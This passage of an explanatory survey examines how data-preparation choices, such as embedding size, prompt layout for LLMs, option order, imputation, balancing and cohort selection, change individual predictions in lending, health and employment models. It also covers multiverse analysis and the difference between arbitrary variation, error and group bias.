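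They took two copies of Wikipedia, collected about a year apart in 2017 and 2018, and trained embeddings on each with three different algorithms. They varied the dimension (how many numbers represent each word) from 25 to 800 and the precision (how many bits store each number) from 1 to 32. For each combination, they trained one model on the 2017 embeddings and another on the 2018 embeddings, then counted the test cases on which the two disagreed. The tasks were judging the sentiment of sentences and recognising names of people, places and organisations.

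Disagreement ranged from about 2% to 26%, depending on the task, the algorithm and the size of the embeddings. Smaller embeddings were less stable. Up to about 1,000 bits per word, each doubling of memory reduced disagreement by an average of 1.3 percentage points:

disagreement ≈ C − 1.3 × log₂(bits per word)

Here C is a constant for each task. Going from 25 to 800 bits per word is five doublings, so it lowers disagreement by about 6.5 points. Above 4 bits per number, extra precision made little difference. On several sentiment tasks, changing the precision altered disagreement considerably while accuracy stayed roughly constant. A developer who compressed the embeddings to save storage and checked only accuracy could therefore miss the effect.

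Leszczynski and colleagues also explain why a new snapshot changes predictions. The predictions of a linear regression without a penalty depend only on the relationships between the words' numbers, not on the numbers themselves. In an exaggerated example, three past borrowers have one-word notes, each word has a one-number embedding, and the model multiplies that number by a fitted coefficient to predict late payments.

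| Note | Late payments | First embedding | Prediction | Doubled | Prediction | New snapshot | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seasonal | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| casual | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| salaried | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the new snapshot, "seasonal" has the same number as "salaried" instead of "casual", so the model must now give seasonal and salaried workers the same prediction. Doubling every number, by contrast, changes no prediction because the coefficient halves. More generally, if X is the table of embeddings and y the outcomes, the predictions for the training cases are X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which stay the same when X is multiplied on the right by any invertible matrix. This is also why the choice of reference category doesn't affect predictions in an unpenalised model.

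Retraining a model can change its predictions even when the embeddings stay the same. Leszczynski and colleagues measured this by keeping full-precision embeddings of 400 numbers fixed and changing only the sentiment model's random seeds. On one set of film-review sentences with CBOW embeddings, switching to the newer snapshot changed 6.6% of predictions, while shuffling the training sentences changed 9.0% and new starting weights changed 3.5%. Across four sentiment tasks and two embedding algorithms, shuffling changed more predictions than the newer snapshot in four of the eight comparisons. A developer using large embeddings could therefore see about as many changes from retraining on the old embeddings as from switching to the new ones. With small embeddings, the snapshot mattered much more.

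These results come from older methods. The researchers mostly kept the embeddings fixed while training the sentiment model. When they let training adjust the embeddings, the disagreement fell substantially.

### Writing a record as a prompt

A developer can also turn the entire record into text and ask a large language model (LLM) for the decision, instead of turning text into numbers. This is most attractive when records contain notes and few labelled examples exist. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) found that, on eight industrial datasets with free-text columns, LLMs given no labelled examples outperformed a specialised model for tables, even though that model was given 16.

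Serialisation requires the developer to choose a layout. Suppose Dana's record has three fields. These layouts all contain the same information:

| Layout | Dana's record |
|---|---|
| Array | Fields: job, years in job, late payments. Values: [driver, 4, 0] |
| List | One line per field: "- job: driver", "- years in job: 4", "- late payments: 0" |
| Sentences | "The job is driver. The years in job is 4. The late payments is 0." |
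| JSON object | {"job": "driver", "years in job": 4, "late payments": 0} |
| Markdown table | A line of field names above a line of values, with vertical bars between columns |

A prompt without labelled examples removes one of the two ways preprocessing can affect an applicant. The model stays the same when the layout changes, so other people's records cannot alter Dana's score through training. Comparing the answers to two layouts therefore directly measures how many individual decisions depend on the layout.

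### Rewriting the same request

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*. A typed decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers tested four of these (Jev, Clef, Kev-27B and GPT-6 Luna Decisions) and three ordinary LLMs (GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B).

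The models classified 3,481 rows from ten datasets, judged whether a table supported each of 2,000 claims, and decided whether each of 5,059 samples was anomalous. Zhang and colleagues sent every request in its original form and then in rewritten forms, using 21 types of rewrite across the three tasks. Some rewrites altered the question, for example by listing "yes" before "no", and others altered the table's layout or the order of its rows or columns. The researchers checked that they could recover the original request from each rewritten one, except when the row order changed. Changing the row order can affect claims about a table's "first" or "last" row, so they left such claims out of the analysis of table rewrites.

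A decision counted as changed if it differed from the model's decision on the original request or if the new answer was unusable. The researchers also resent the original request unchanged to measure rerun variation, including any effect of the computing conditions described earlier. In the original form of the row task, each row was an array of values. The table gives the percentage of row classifications that changed.

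| Model | Same request again | List | Sentences | JSON | Markdown | Columns reversed | At least one of six table rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 33.8 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 15.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 19.9 | 39.6 |
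| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 23.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 35.5 |

Changing the layout altered 12% to 21% of the classifications. For six of the models, this is far more than resending the same request did. The exception is GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers ran at a setting that makes its answers partly random. Resending an identical request changed 13.3% of its classifications, so most of the 17% to 18% that changed with the layout may not be due to it.

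The last column is a form of ambiguity, so it depends on the number of rewrites, which here include the four layouts and two changes of column order. Zhang and colleagues report that for the models with downloadable weights, re-sending the request changed only 2% to 9% of rows, compared with about a third under the rewrites. On the other two tasks, 18% to 38% of items changed under at least one rewrite for the decision models. The share was 63% for GPT-6 Luna, again partly because of its random answers.

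### Whether accuracy stayed the same

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* states in its introduction that accuracy "stays almost the same" when the table is written differently, but the detailed results support this for only some rewrites. On the row task, replacing the array with JSON raised Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted equally) by 7.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B and by about 4 points for four other models. The array was the weakest layout for six of the seven models, so a developer who tested several layouts would usually have had a reason to reject it.

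Column order is a clearer example of a choice that can't be settled by accuracy. Shuffling or reversing the columns changed between 15% and 18% of the classifications made by Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, but changed their Macro-F1 by at most one point. Nothing about the applicants makes it right to put job before income, and performance gave almost no reason to prefer one order.

The order of the possible answers can also matter. GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same decision for identical requests, but reversing the options changed 23% of its row classifications. On every task, nearly all the changed decisions moved to the option now listed first. A lender who tested such a system by sending Dana's application twice would conclude that it was consistent, even though writing "refuse or lend" instead of "lend or refuse" might change the result.

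The order of applicants in a request can also affect how they are classified. The decision models received 16 rows per request, with a separate question about each. Reordering the questions changed 14.9% of Clef's classifications, although the rows themselves stayed the same. For the other three decision models, reordering had either almost no effect or no more effect than resending the same request.

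The models were not very accurate on the row task, which leaves more room for their outputs to disagree. Without labelled examples, their Macro-F1 was between 44.0 and 62.5, while a conventional model trained on all the available data reached 80.0. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt helped most models, but the developer then had to choose how to present them. Putting the examples in a different order, or writing them as text instead of arrays, changed 7% to 12% of the decision models' classifications.

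### Which decisions change

Zhang and colleagues explain the changes using the margin, which is the log probability of the chosen answer minus that of the next most probable answer. Suppose a model gives Dana a 55% probability of "refuse" and 45% of "lend". Her margin is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If a new layout shifts the margin by 0.3 towards "lend", the probability of "refuse" falls to 47.5% and she gets the loan. The same shift reduces another applicant's probability of "refuse" from 90% to 87%, so the decision stays the same.

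For the decision models, the assumption that a rewrite adds a small shift to each margin, nearly independent of the item, predicted well how often decisions changed at every level of confidence. It also explains why accuracy may hardly change. The changed decisions are concentrated among borderline cases, where the model is right about as often as it is wrong, so corrections and new mistakes roughly cancel out.

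The decision models' answers were much more stable when their confidence was high. In row classification, 0.9% to 3.1% of the quarter of answers with the highest probabilities changed under at least one table rewrite, compared with 32% to 40% of all answers. Reviewers might therefore use the probability to choose which cases to check. This worked less well for GPT-6 Luna Decisions when it checked claims, where 15.5% of the most confident quarter changed.

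Among the ordinary LLMs, the result for Qwen3.8-27B depended on how the researchers measured confidence. When they used the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the model's original decision, only 2.6% of its most confident quarter of decisions changed. When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, 23.4% changed. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 26.8% by either method. On the row and anomaly tasks, 17% to 23% of the decision models' answers were wrong even though they stayed the same under every table rewrite.

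### How layout separates values from their labels

A language model receives a table as one long sequence, so the layout determines which items are next to each other. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested whether this affects the model's ability to find a value. Consider three applicants written in two ways:

- By rows: the fields are name, job and late payments. Dana, driver, 0. Omar, nurse, 2. Priya, clerk, 1.
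- By columns: Name: Dana, Omar, Priya. Job: driver, nurse, clerk. Late payments: 0, 2, 1.

In the first version, the model has to identify Dana's late payments as the third value in her row, and a mistake may lead it to use another of her fields. In the second version, the label is next to the values, but the model has to identify the first value as Dana's, and a mistake may lead it to use Omar's late payments.

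Ma and colleagues tested three small language models on artificial tables of 256 cells, ranging from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Each question identified a row by one of its values and asked for another value in that row. They wrote out the same 300 tables of each shape both row by row and column by column. The row-by-row layout scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher on the tallest tables, while the column-by-column layout scored 35 to 59 points higher on the widest.

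The mistakes followed the pattern in the example. When one model received the widest tables written row by row, its answer came from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4%. With the tallest tables written column by column, its answer came from the correct column 77% of the time and from the correct row 7%. In a separate experiment with lists, the researchers gave one of the models the same labelled items either grouped or mixed up. With 16 items per group, accuracy was 33% when the groups were intact and 11% when they were fully mixed.

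A single loan application with 40 fields resembles a very wide table with one row. If the field names are at the top and the values in an array below, the model has to match the twenty-third value with the twenty-third name. A list or JSON object puts each name beside its value. This may be why the array was usually the weakest layout in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although they used different models and asked for judgements instead of simple lookups. Ma and colleagues do not identify the mechanism inside the models, and the finding does not explain why reversing the columns changes so many decisions, since names and values are just as far apart in a reversed array.

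### Lists and sentences in kidney-disease screening

The best layout can vary with the model and the rest of the prompt. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) tested how well five LLMs screen for early chronic kidney disease, using records of 284 adults in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had the disease. They wrote each record either as a list ("Anemia: Yes") or as sentences ("The patient has diabetes"). They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people classified correctly, and is 0.50 for guessing.

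With a small set of selected features, no labelled examples and a prompt written as an instruction, Qwen-3 scored 0.78 with the list and 0.62 with sentences, while Mistral scored 0.77 and 0.79. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini only with a conversational prompt. It scored higher with the list when given the selected features (0.77 against 0.70), but higher with sentences when given all the features (0.75 against 0.70).

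Kabir and Munira do not report how many participants received different predictions, but the scores imply a minimum. A fall from 0.78 to 0.62 means that the sum of the two shares fell by 0.32. Even if the whole fall was among the 112 sick people, about 36 of them must have received a different prediction, or roughly 13% of all participants. The number is higher if part of the fall was among the larger group of healthy people, or if some changes cancelled out.

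A clinic using Qwen-3 would have good reason to choose the list, so this difference is not arbitrary. The templates also differ slightly in meaning, since a clinician could distinguish the list's "History of diabetes" from the sentence version's "has diabetes". The 2-point difference for Mistral gives much less reason to prefer either template, but it does not measure how many people's predictions depended on the choice.

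### How much comes from scoring the answers

Some measured sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven LLMs on six sets of questions, each with 12 differently worded prompt templates. Many earlier studies had used rigid scoring rules, such as searching the output for an expected pattern or comparing the probabilities of the option labels. A new template can change the form of an answer without changing its meaning, so a rule that looks for "B" may mark the answer wrong when the model writes out the correct option in full.

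Hua and colleagues compared such rules with a second LLM that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rigid rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under the rigid rule but only 0.5 points with the LLM judge. The researchers conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to templates comes from the scoring method.

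This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but individual answers still varied. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, while for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. That share was 12% for one set of short factual questions and 48% for a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues regard the 73% as a sign that templates have minimal impact, which is reasonable for ranking models, but the 27% matters more to a person whose application the model is assessing. These figures also don't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

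The objection applies unevenly to the other studies. It does not explain the changes in the typed decision models, because they return probabilities for the permitted answers and nobody has to interpret their text. One of Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.3-70B does fit the objection. When they rephrased the row task as a yes-or-no question, more than half of the model's outputs were unusable under a strict rule, mostly because it wrote "Yes" or "Yes." instead of the exact answer required. Ignoring capital letters and full stops reduced the share of changed decisions to 13.0%. For the layouts in the row task, however, no model had more than 5% unusable outputs, too few to account for most of the changes.

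The objection applies more to the results of Kabir and Munira, who compared the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the difference between lists and sentences could therefore come from this scoring method instead of the model's assessment of the patient. The objection applies less to Ma and colleagues' results, because 95% to 100% of the outputs contained a value from the table, and most wrong answers were values from the wrong cell.

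In a deployed system, the rule that converts the model's answer into a decision is part of the pipeline. If a lender's software accepts "yes" but rejects "Yes.", and a new prompt layout makes the second form more common, some applicants will get a different result even though the model's answer means the same. Correcting the rule removes that difference, but it does not help an applicant for whom the model's answer has changed from yes to no.

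## Experiments that vary many choices at once

Most of the experiments on encoding, imputation and text changed one choice at a time. Developers make all these choices together, and the effect of one can depend on another. For example, changing the reference category alters a linear model's predictions only if the model has a penalty. A multiverse analysis looks for such dependence by running every combination of a set of defensible choices and comparing the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) adapted the method from psychology in *One Model Many Scores*. Researchers in psychology had introduced it in 2016 to test how much a published result depended on data preparation.

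### Running every combination

The analyst first lists the choices and their options, including choices that developers usually make out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of income. The analyst then builds and runs a pipeline for every combination and records the results, which can be overall accuracy, a measure of fairness between groups, or each person's score. Finally, the analyst works out how much of the variation in the results comes from each choice.

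Dana's lender had four data-preparation choices with three options each, which gives 81 ways to prepare the data. With three possible algorithms, there are 243 pipelines. Training each with 20 seeds to measure rerun variation takes 4,860 runs. Changing one choice at a time from a standard pipeline would need only 11 pipelines, but it could not show whether the effect of one choice depends on the others.

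A smaller example shows how to divide up the variation. Suppose the lender tries two ways of filling in Dana's income and two algorithms, and gets these default risks for her:

| | Mean imputation | Median imputation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Tree | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Average | 8.5% | 12.5% | 10.5% |

The four risks have a variance of 7.25. The two imputation averages are each 2 points from the overall average, which accounts for 2² = 4 of the variance, or 55%. The two algorithm averages are each 1.5 points away, which accounts for 1.5² = 2.25, or 31%. The remaining 1, or 14%, comes from the interaction between the two choices, because switching from mean to median imputation adds 2 points under regression but 6 under the tree. Five choices have 31 such effects, 5 from single choices and 26 from interactions.

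### Which choices changed group fairness

Simson and colleagues used American census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and predicted whether each had public health insurance. They varied nine choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| Drop small racial groups from the training data | 5 |
| Scale the numerical columns | 2 |
| Group ages into ranges | 4 |
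| Group incomes into ranges | 4 |
| Encode ordered categories as one-hot columns or integers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| Balance the training and test sets by insurance status, race, both or neither | 4 |
| Cutoff for turning scores into decisions | 3 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 61,440 pipelines. For each one, Simson and colleagues calculated the equalised odds difference between racial groups. This compares the true positive rate (TPR), the share of insured people whom the model classifies as insured, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of uninsured people whom it classifies as insured:

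difference = max(highest TPR − lowest TPR, highest FPR − lowest FPR)

A value of 0 means both rates are the same in every group, and 1 is the largest possible gap. The pipelines covered this whole range. Accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%, and the F1 score from 0 to 0.598. Fairness and performance were only weakly correlated, and most pipelines had similar F1 scores but very different fairness scores. The extremes are less informative because some of these models were poor. For example, a model that classifies everyone as uninsured has a difference of 0 because both rates are zero in every group.

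The method of splitting the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% of the variance in fairness, its interaction with the cutoff for 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%. The other 508 effects together accounted for about 23%, and none exceeded 0.8%. The largest effect involving scaling, encoding or grouping values into ranges was 0.7%.

Simson and colleagues were surprised that the data split mattered so much. This is probably because the measure uses the largest gap between any two groups, so a very small group can determine it. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If the test set contains only one insured person from that group, the group's true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, and it may change when a different split puts someone else in the test set. The researchers repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and got very similar importances.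 This shows that the split regularly matters, but not that one way of balancing it is fairer, because chance differences in who lands in the test set could matter just as much every time.

Running a full grid takes a lot of computation, but a random 1% of the pipelines, about 614, was enough to identify the most important choices. The sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor ones.

### Picking the pipeline that looks fair

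A developer who has run a multiverse analysis can keep the pipeline with the best fairness score and report only that one. The score is likely to be too good, even if the developer doesn't mean to deceive anyone. Suppose all 243 pipelines have a true gap of 15 percentage points between two groups, and the sampling error in each measured gap has a standard deviation of 3 points. If these errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average between 6 and 7 points, but the chosen pipeline would still have a gap of about 15 points on new applicants. The pipelines are usually tested on the same people, so their errors are partly shared and the apparent improvement would be smaller, but still misleading.

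The developer can also change how they evaluate the model without changing the model itself. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of 1,000 insured White people, 82% of 900 insured people in a second group and 50% of 100 in a third. If the developer compares the three groups separately, the largest gap is 32 points. If they merge the second and third groups into one "minority" group, its rate is 78.8% and the gap is 1.2 points.

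Simson and colleagues evaluated each model in 28 ways. They compared racial groups separately or merged, kept or removed small groups from the test data, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or people who had not served in the military. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under the most favourable one. The researchers use the term "fairness hacking" for deliberately choosing an evaluation that makes a model look fairer.

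They recommend publishing the complete results alongside the final system. A reader can then see whether a good score is typical or exceptional, so the developer cannot present the best of 28 evaluations as if it were the only one. A developer could still leave unfavourable options off the original list. An outside body could limit this by deciding in advance which groups and populations the evaluation must include.

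### Deciding which patients to include

Some of the earliest preprocessing choices determine whose records enter the data. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) studied these choices in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, where the task was to predict which COVID-19 patients would die in hospital. They used a database of records from more than 70 American health care institutions and included only adults first diagnosed between August 2020 and December 2021.

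They began with four choices, each with two options:

- identify COVID-19 cases by laboratory test or by diagnostic code
- identify hospital stays by a text search or by the database's own variable
- link a positive test to a hospital stay if it came up to 7 or up to 10 days before admission
- require an exact admission time or accept records with only a date

These choices produce 16 versions of the patient group. Two more choices, whether to drop records with no provider identifier and whether to drop records with no location, bring the total to 64. The researchers trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models on each version and tested every model on every version.

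In the analysis of 16 versions, requiring an admission time was the most influential choice. It affects both which patients are included and which of their measurements are used. The models use measurements from the first 48 hours in hospital, which the developer can count exactly only if the admission time is recorded. With only a date, the developer has to count two calendar days, so a patient admitted at 11 p.m. would have 25 hours of measurements and one admitted at 1 a.m. would have 47.

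With 64 versions, admission time was still important, but other choices mattered too. The researchers single out the provider identifier, but they label the choices inconsistently and may mean the location filter. Their importance scores rank the choices but don't show whether requiring an admission time raised or lowered performance.

The table gives the range of AUC values across the 64 versions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

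| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.68–0.78 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Women | 0.70–0.80 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.60–0.91 |
| White | 0.68–0.75 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Black | 0.69–0.78 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.61–0.90 |
| Asian | 0.71–0.81 | 0.66–0.93 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Hispanic | 0.71–0.81 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.62–0.93 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.68–0.77 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 |

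For Asian patients, the AUC of gradient boosting ranged from no better than guessing to almost perfect. AUC is noisier in small groups, so some of this range may be due to chance. The figures for all patients together are hard to reconcile, because the highest AUC for gradient boosting was 0.86 across the original 16 versions but only 0.78 across the 64, which should include those 16.

The tests used different patient groups, so a change in AUC may mean that the model changed or that the patients were easier to rank. The researchers did not repeat training with new seeds or report confidence intervals. Their data split always put a given patient on the same side of the train/test split, so they could have compared the risks that models trained on different versions of the data predicted for the same person, but they reported only overall and group results.

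### Balancing and filtering

When one outcome is rare, developers often balance the training data by duplicating the rare cases or deleting some of the common ones. A popular alternative, SMOTE, invents new cases between two similar existing ones:

new case = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ between 0 and 1

If two defaulters earn 20,000 and 30,000 and λ is 0.4, the invented defaulter earns 24,000. Filtering removes columns that have no clear statistical relationship with the outcome.

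In *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus and Biecek applied ten balancing methods and two filters to 21 datasets. In the most unbalanced dataset, the common outcome was about 130 times as frequent as the rare one. For each version of the data, they trained a set of tree-based models, kept those that performed within 0.05 of the best one, and measured how often each model's predictions differed from the best model's. They reported the largest of these rates, which Marx and colleagues call "discrepancy", and the average, which Cavus and Biecek call "obscurity".

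All ten balancing methods increased disagreement. The researchers report an average discrepancy of about 0.4 and an obscurity of 0.1 for the original data, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 for one variant of SMOTE. Standard SMOTE improved accuracy, raising the AUC by about 0.1, while Near Miss, which keeps the common cases closest to the rare ones, raised it by only 0.02 and had a discrepancy of about 0.7.

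Cavus and Biecek also conclude that filtering was "instrumental in reducing predictive multiplicity", but their own tests mostly do not support this as a general claim. Filtering lowered discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.3 with one balancing method, but the overall differences between filtered and unfiltered data were far from statistically significant (p = 0.88 for discrepancy and 0.78 for obscurity). In a second test, which accounted for the balancing method, only obscurity differed significantly, and the researchers describe that difference as an increase. The first test did not account for the same datasets appearing under every filter, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

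Like the ambiguity figures for imputation, these measures compare models trained on the same version of the data, so they would not detect a change that made every model refuse Dana instead of lending to her. Balancing can easily produce such a change. Suppose 5% of past borrowers defaulted and the developer duplicates defaulters until they make up half of the data. This multiplies the odds of default by 19, so if the model fits both versions well, an applicant's predicted risk rises from 2% before balancing to about 28% after. Unless the developer corrects the scores or moves the threshold, a lender that refuses applicants at 10% would refuse anyone whose original predicted risk was above about 0.6%.

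### Comparing lists of jobseekers

In *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) compared which German jobseekers different models selected as most likely to be unemployed for more than a year. Employment agencies in several countries use such predictions to decide who gets extra support. The researchers trained four types of model on records from 2010 to 2015, scored 89,710 periods of unemployment that began in 2016, and listed the 10% or 25% with the highest predicted risk.

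They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity J, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When the lists are equally long, the share of one list that also appears on the other is 2J/(1 + J). For the random forest and gradient boosting, J was 0.651 for the 10% lists, so 79% of the cases on one list were also on the other and 21% were not. The disagreement rate counts both the cases that left the list and those that replaced them, so it is 2 × 21% × 10%, or about 4.2% of all cases. The table applies this calculation to Bach and colleagues' results.

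| Models compared | Share of 10% list replaced | Disagreement rate, 10% list | Share of 25% list replaced | Disagreement rate, 25% list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 21% | 4.2% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Penalised regression and gradient boosting | 28% | 5.6% | 16% | 7.8% |
| Unpenalised regression and gradient boosting | 38% | 7.6% | 31% | 15.4% |

Switching from the random forest to gradient boosting would replace about 1,900 of the 8,971 cases on the 10% list. The two lists were almost equally good, since 36.6% of the cases on one and 37.2% on the other led to long-term unemployment. Unpenalised regression was weaker, at 32.8%, so an agency would have a reason to reject it. The 25% lists overlapped more, but the choice of model affected more people because the lists were longer.

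Bach and colleagues compared one fitted version of each model, so some of the difference between the random forest and gradient boosting might come from the random seed. They varied the type of model, the training years, the cutoff, and whether the model used gender and nationality, but not encoding or imputation. Their results therefore show how much a modelling choice can change individual outputs, and apply to preprocessing only by analogy. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) studied group results in a companion paper, *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, and found that such models can be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups even when they perform well on average.

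### Changing one part of a heart-risk model at a time

In their study of QRISK, Pate and colleagues directly tested a preprocessing choice. They started with model A, which uses the same variables as QRISK2, and made one change at each step. The table shows where the middle 95% of risks fell for patients whose risk under model A was 9–10%.

| Model | Change from the previous model | Women | Men |
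|---|---|---|---|
| B | Added the extra risk factors in QRISK3, such as migraine | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
| C | Added other risk factors, such as anxiety | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| D | Added a trend over time | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| E | Added region | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| F | Filled gaps in patients' records with random imputed values instead of means | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

Models E and F are the same fitted model and differ only in how they fill in missing data for the patients being scored. Pate and colleagues compared each with model A in 200,000 men. Under model E, 1,953 men moved above the 10% threshold for statins and 4,744 moved below it. Under model F, 2,850 moved above it and 5,563 moved below. The change in imputation therefore altered eligibility for at least 897 + 819 = 1,716 men, or 0.9%. The same calculation for 200,000 women gives at least 637, or 0.3%. These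 are minimums because opposite changes cancel out. Some of the changes reflect the random draw.

Accounting for the trend over time had a much larger effect, but it was not an arbitrary choice. The rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, so a patient entering the data in 2016 had roughly half the risk of a similar patient in 1998 (0.96¹⁸ ≈ 0.48). Pate and colleagues estimate that QRISK2 would classify 6.7 million people in England as high-risk and that model F would move 3.8 million of them below the threshold. The detailed results show that these people would lose eligibility for statins, although the study's abstract describes them as newly eligible.

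The usual performance measure, Harrell's C, hardly changed, ranging from 0.86 to 0.87 for women. It measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a model that overestimated everyone's risk by the same proportion would have the same C as one that did not. Comparing predicted with observed risks could detect this error. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* likewise reports substantial changes in individual QRISK3 predictions after researchers allowed for differences between medical practices.

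### Whether preprocessing matters more than the choice of model

Haghighathoseini and colleagues write that differences in preprocessing, "rather than model selection alone", can substantially influence performance. They did not test whether preprocessing matters more than the choice of model, but their results suggest that the two effects depend on each other. For White patients, the AUC varied by 7 points across the 64 versions with logistic regression and by 29 points with gradient boosting.

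Simson and colleagues varied the type of model and the grouping of incomes in one grid, and neither had much effect by itself. The two choices appeared among the ten largest effects only in interactions, none of which explained more than 0.8% of the variance. The study measured group fairness, so it provides little evidence about effects on individuals.

Any such ranking also depends on which options the analyst includes, so it is meaningful only for a stated list of options. In the example with Dana's income, imputation accounted for 55% of the variance and the algorithm for 31%. Suppose the lender adds a neural network that predicts 17% with mean imputation and 19% with median. The algorithm would then account for 79% of the variance and imputation for 16%, although switching from mean to median would still change her predicted risk by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 4 before.

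For individual decisions, the closest comparison comes from Pate and colleagues' data. Replacing the QRISK2 risk factors with those of QRISK3 changed statin eligibility for 0.9% of men and 1.1% of women, while changing the imputation method affected at least 0.9% of men and 0.3% of women. For men, a preprocessing choice may therefore have mattered as much as a revision of the model's variables. Both comparisons used the same type of survival model, so they don't cover the choice of algorithm. An analyst could run a more direct test on Bach and colleagues' data by training all four models with several encoding and imputation methods, repeating each run with new seeds, and counting how many jobseekers each change adds to or removes from the list.

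## When the variation is arbitrary, and whether that wrongs anyone

A preprocessing choice can move someone across a decision threshold for a good reason. When Pate and colleagues allowed for the falling rate of cardiovascular disease, many patients dropped below the threshold for statins because the older model had overestimated their risk. In the late-payment example, by contrast, the choice between districts A and C as the reference category determined whether people in B got a loan, but there was no reason, either to do with the borrowers or with predicting late payments, to choose A over C.

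A difference in output is arbitrary variation if no reason about the person or the purpose of the decision supports it, however the developer made the choice. Black and colleagues instead apply "arbitrary" to the way a choice is made. They call a selection arbitrary if nobody thought about it, and random if somebody deliberately left it to chance. By their usage, a lender who tosses a coin between A and C chooses randomly, not arbitrarily. But the resulting difference for people in B is still arbitrary variation as defined here, because the way a coin lands is no reason to refuse anyone a loan.

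*Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* (2023) instead offers a technical test, under which predictions can count as arbitrary if small changes in the training data or the model's specification reverse the decisions about some people. This test is easier to apply because nobody has to judge reasons, but it also covers changes that have a good reason. If ten welders repay their loans and the lender adds their records to the training data, the new model may approve a welder whom the old model would have refused, and the new repayments justify that change.

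### Error, group bias and uncertainty

An error is a prediction that turns out wrong, whether or not it depended on an arbitrary preprocessing choice. Suppose every defensible pipeline lends to a nurse with a spotless record, who then loses her job and defaults. All the pipelines made an error, but choosing a different one would not have changed the decision. A correct decision can also depend on an arbitrary choice. In the earlier table of five borrowers, pipeline B rightly lent to Femi, but pipeline A, which was just as accurate, refused him.

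Group bias and arbitrariness can occur separately. If every pipeline refuses the same 30% of creditworthy women and the same 10% of creditworthy men, the women have a serious complaint about bias, but not about arbitrariness. Two pipelines could also each refuse 10% of both groups but pick different people, which is arbitrary without favoring either group. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that methods designed only for accuracy and group fairness can worsen conflicts between equally good models, and proposes arbitrariness as a third criterion.

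Real uncertainty about an outcome is harder to separate from arbitrary variation. Suppose all the good models give one applicant a 50% chance of default, while for another applicant half of them predict 0% and half predict 100%. Nobody can tell whether the first applicant will repay, but she gets the same prediction from every model. The second applicant's predicted risk is either 0% or 100%, depending on which model is used.

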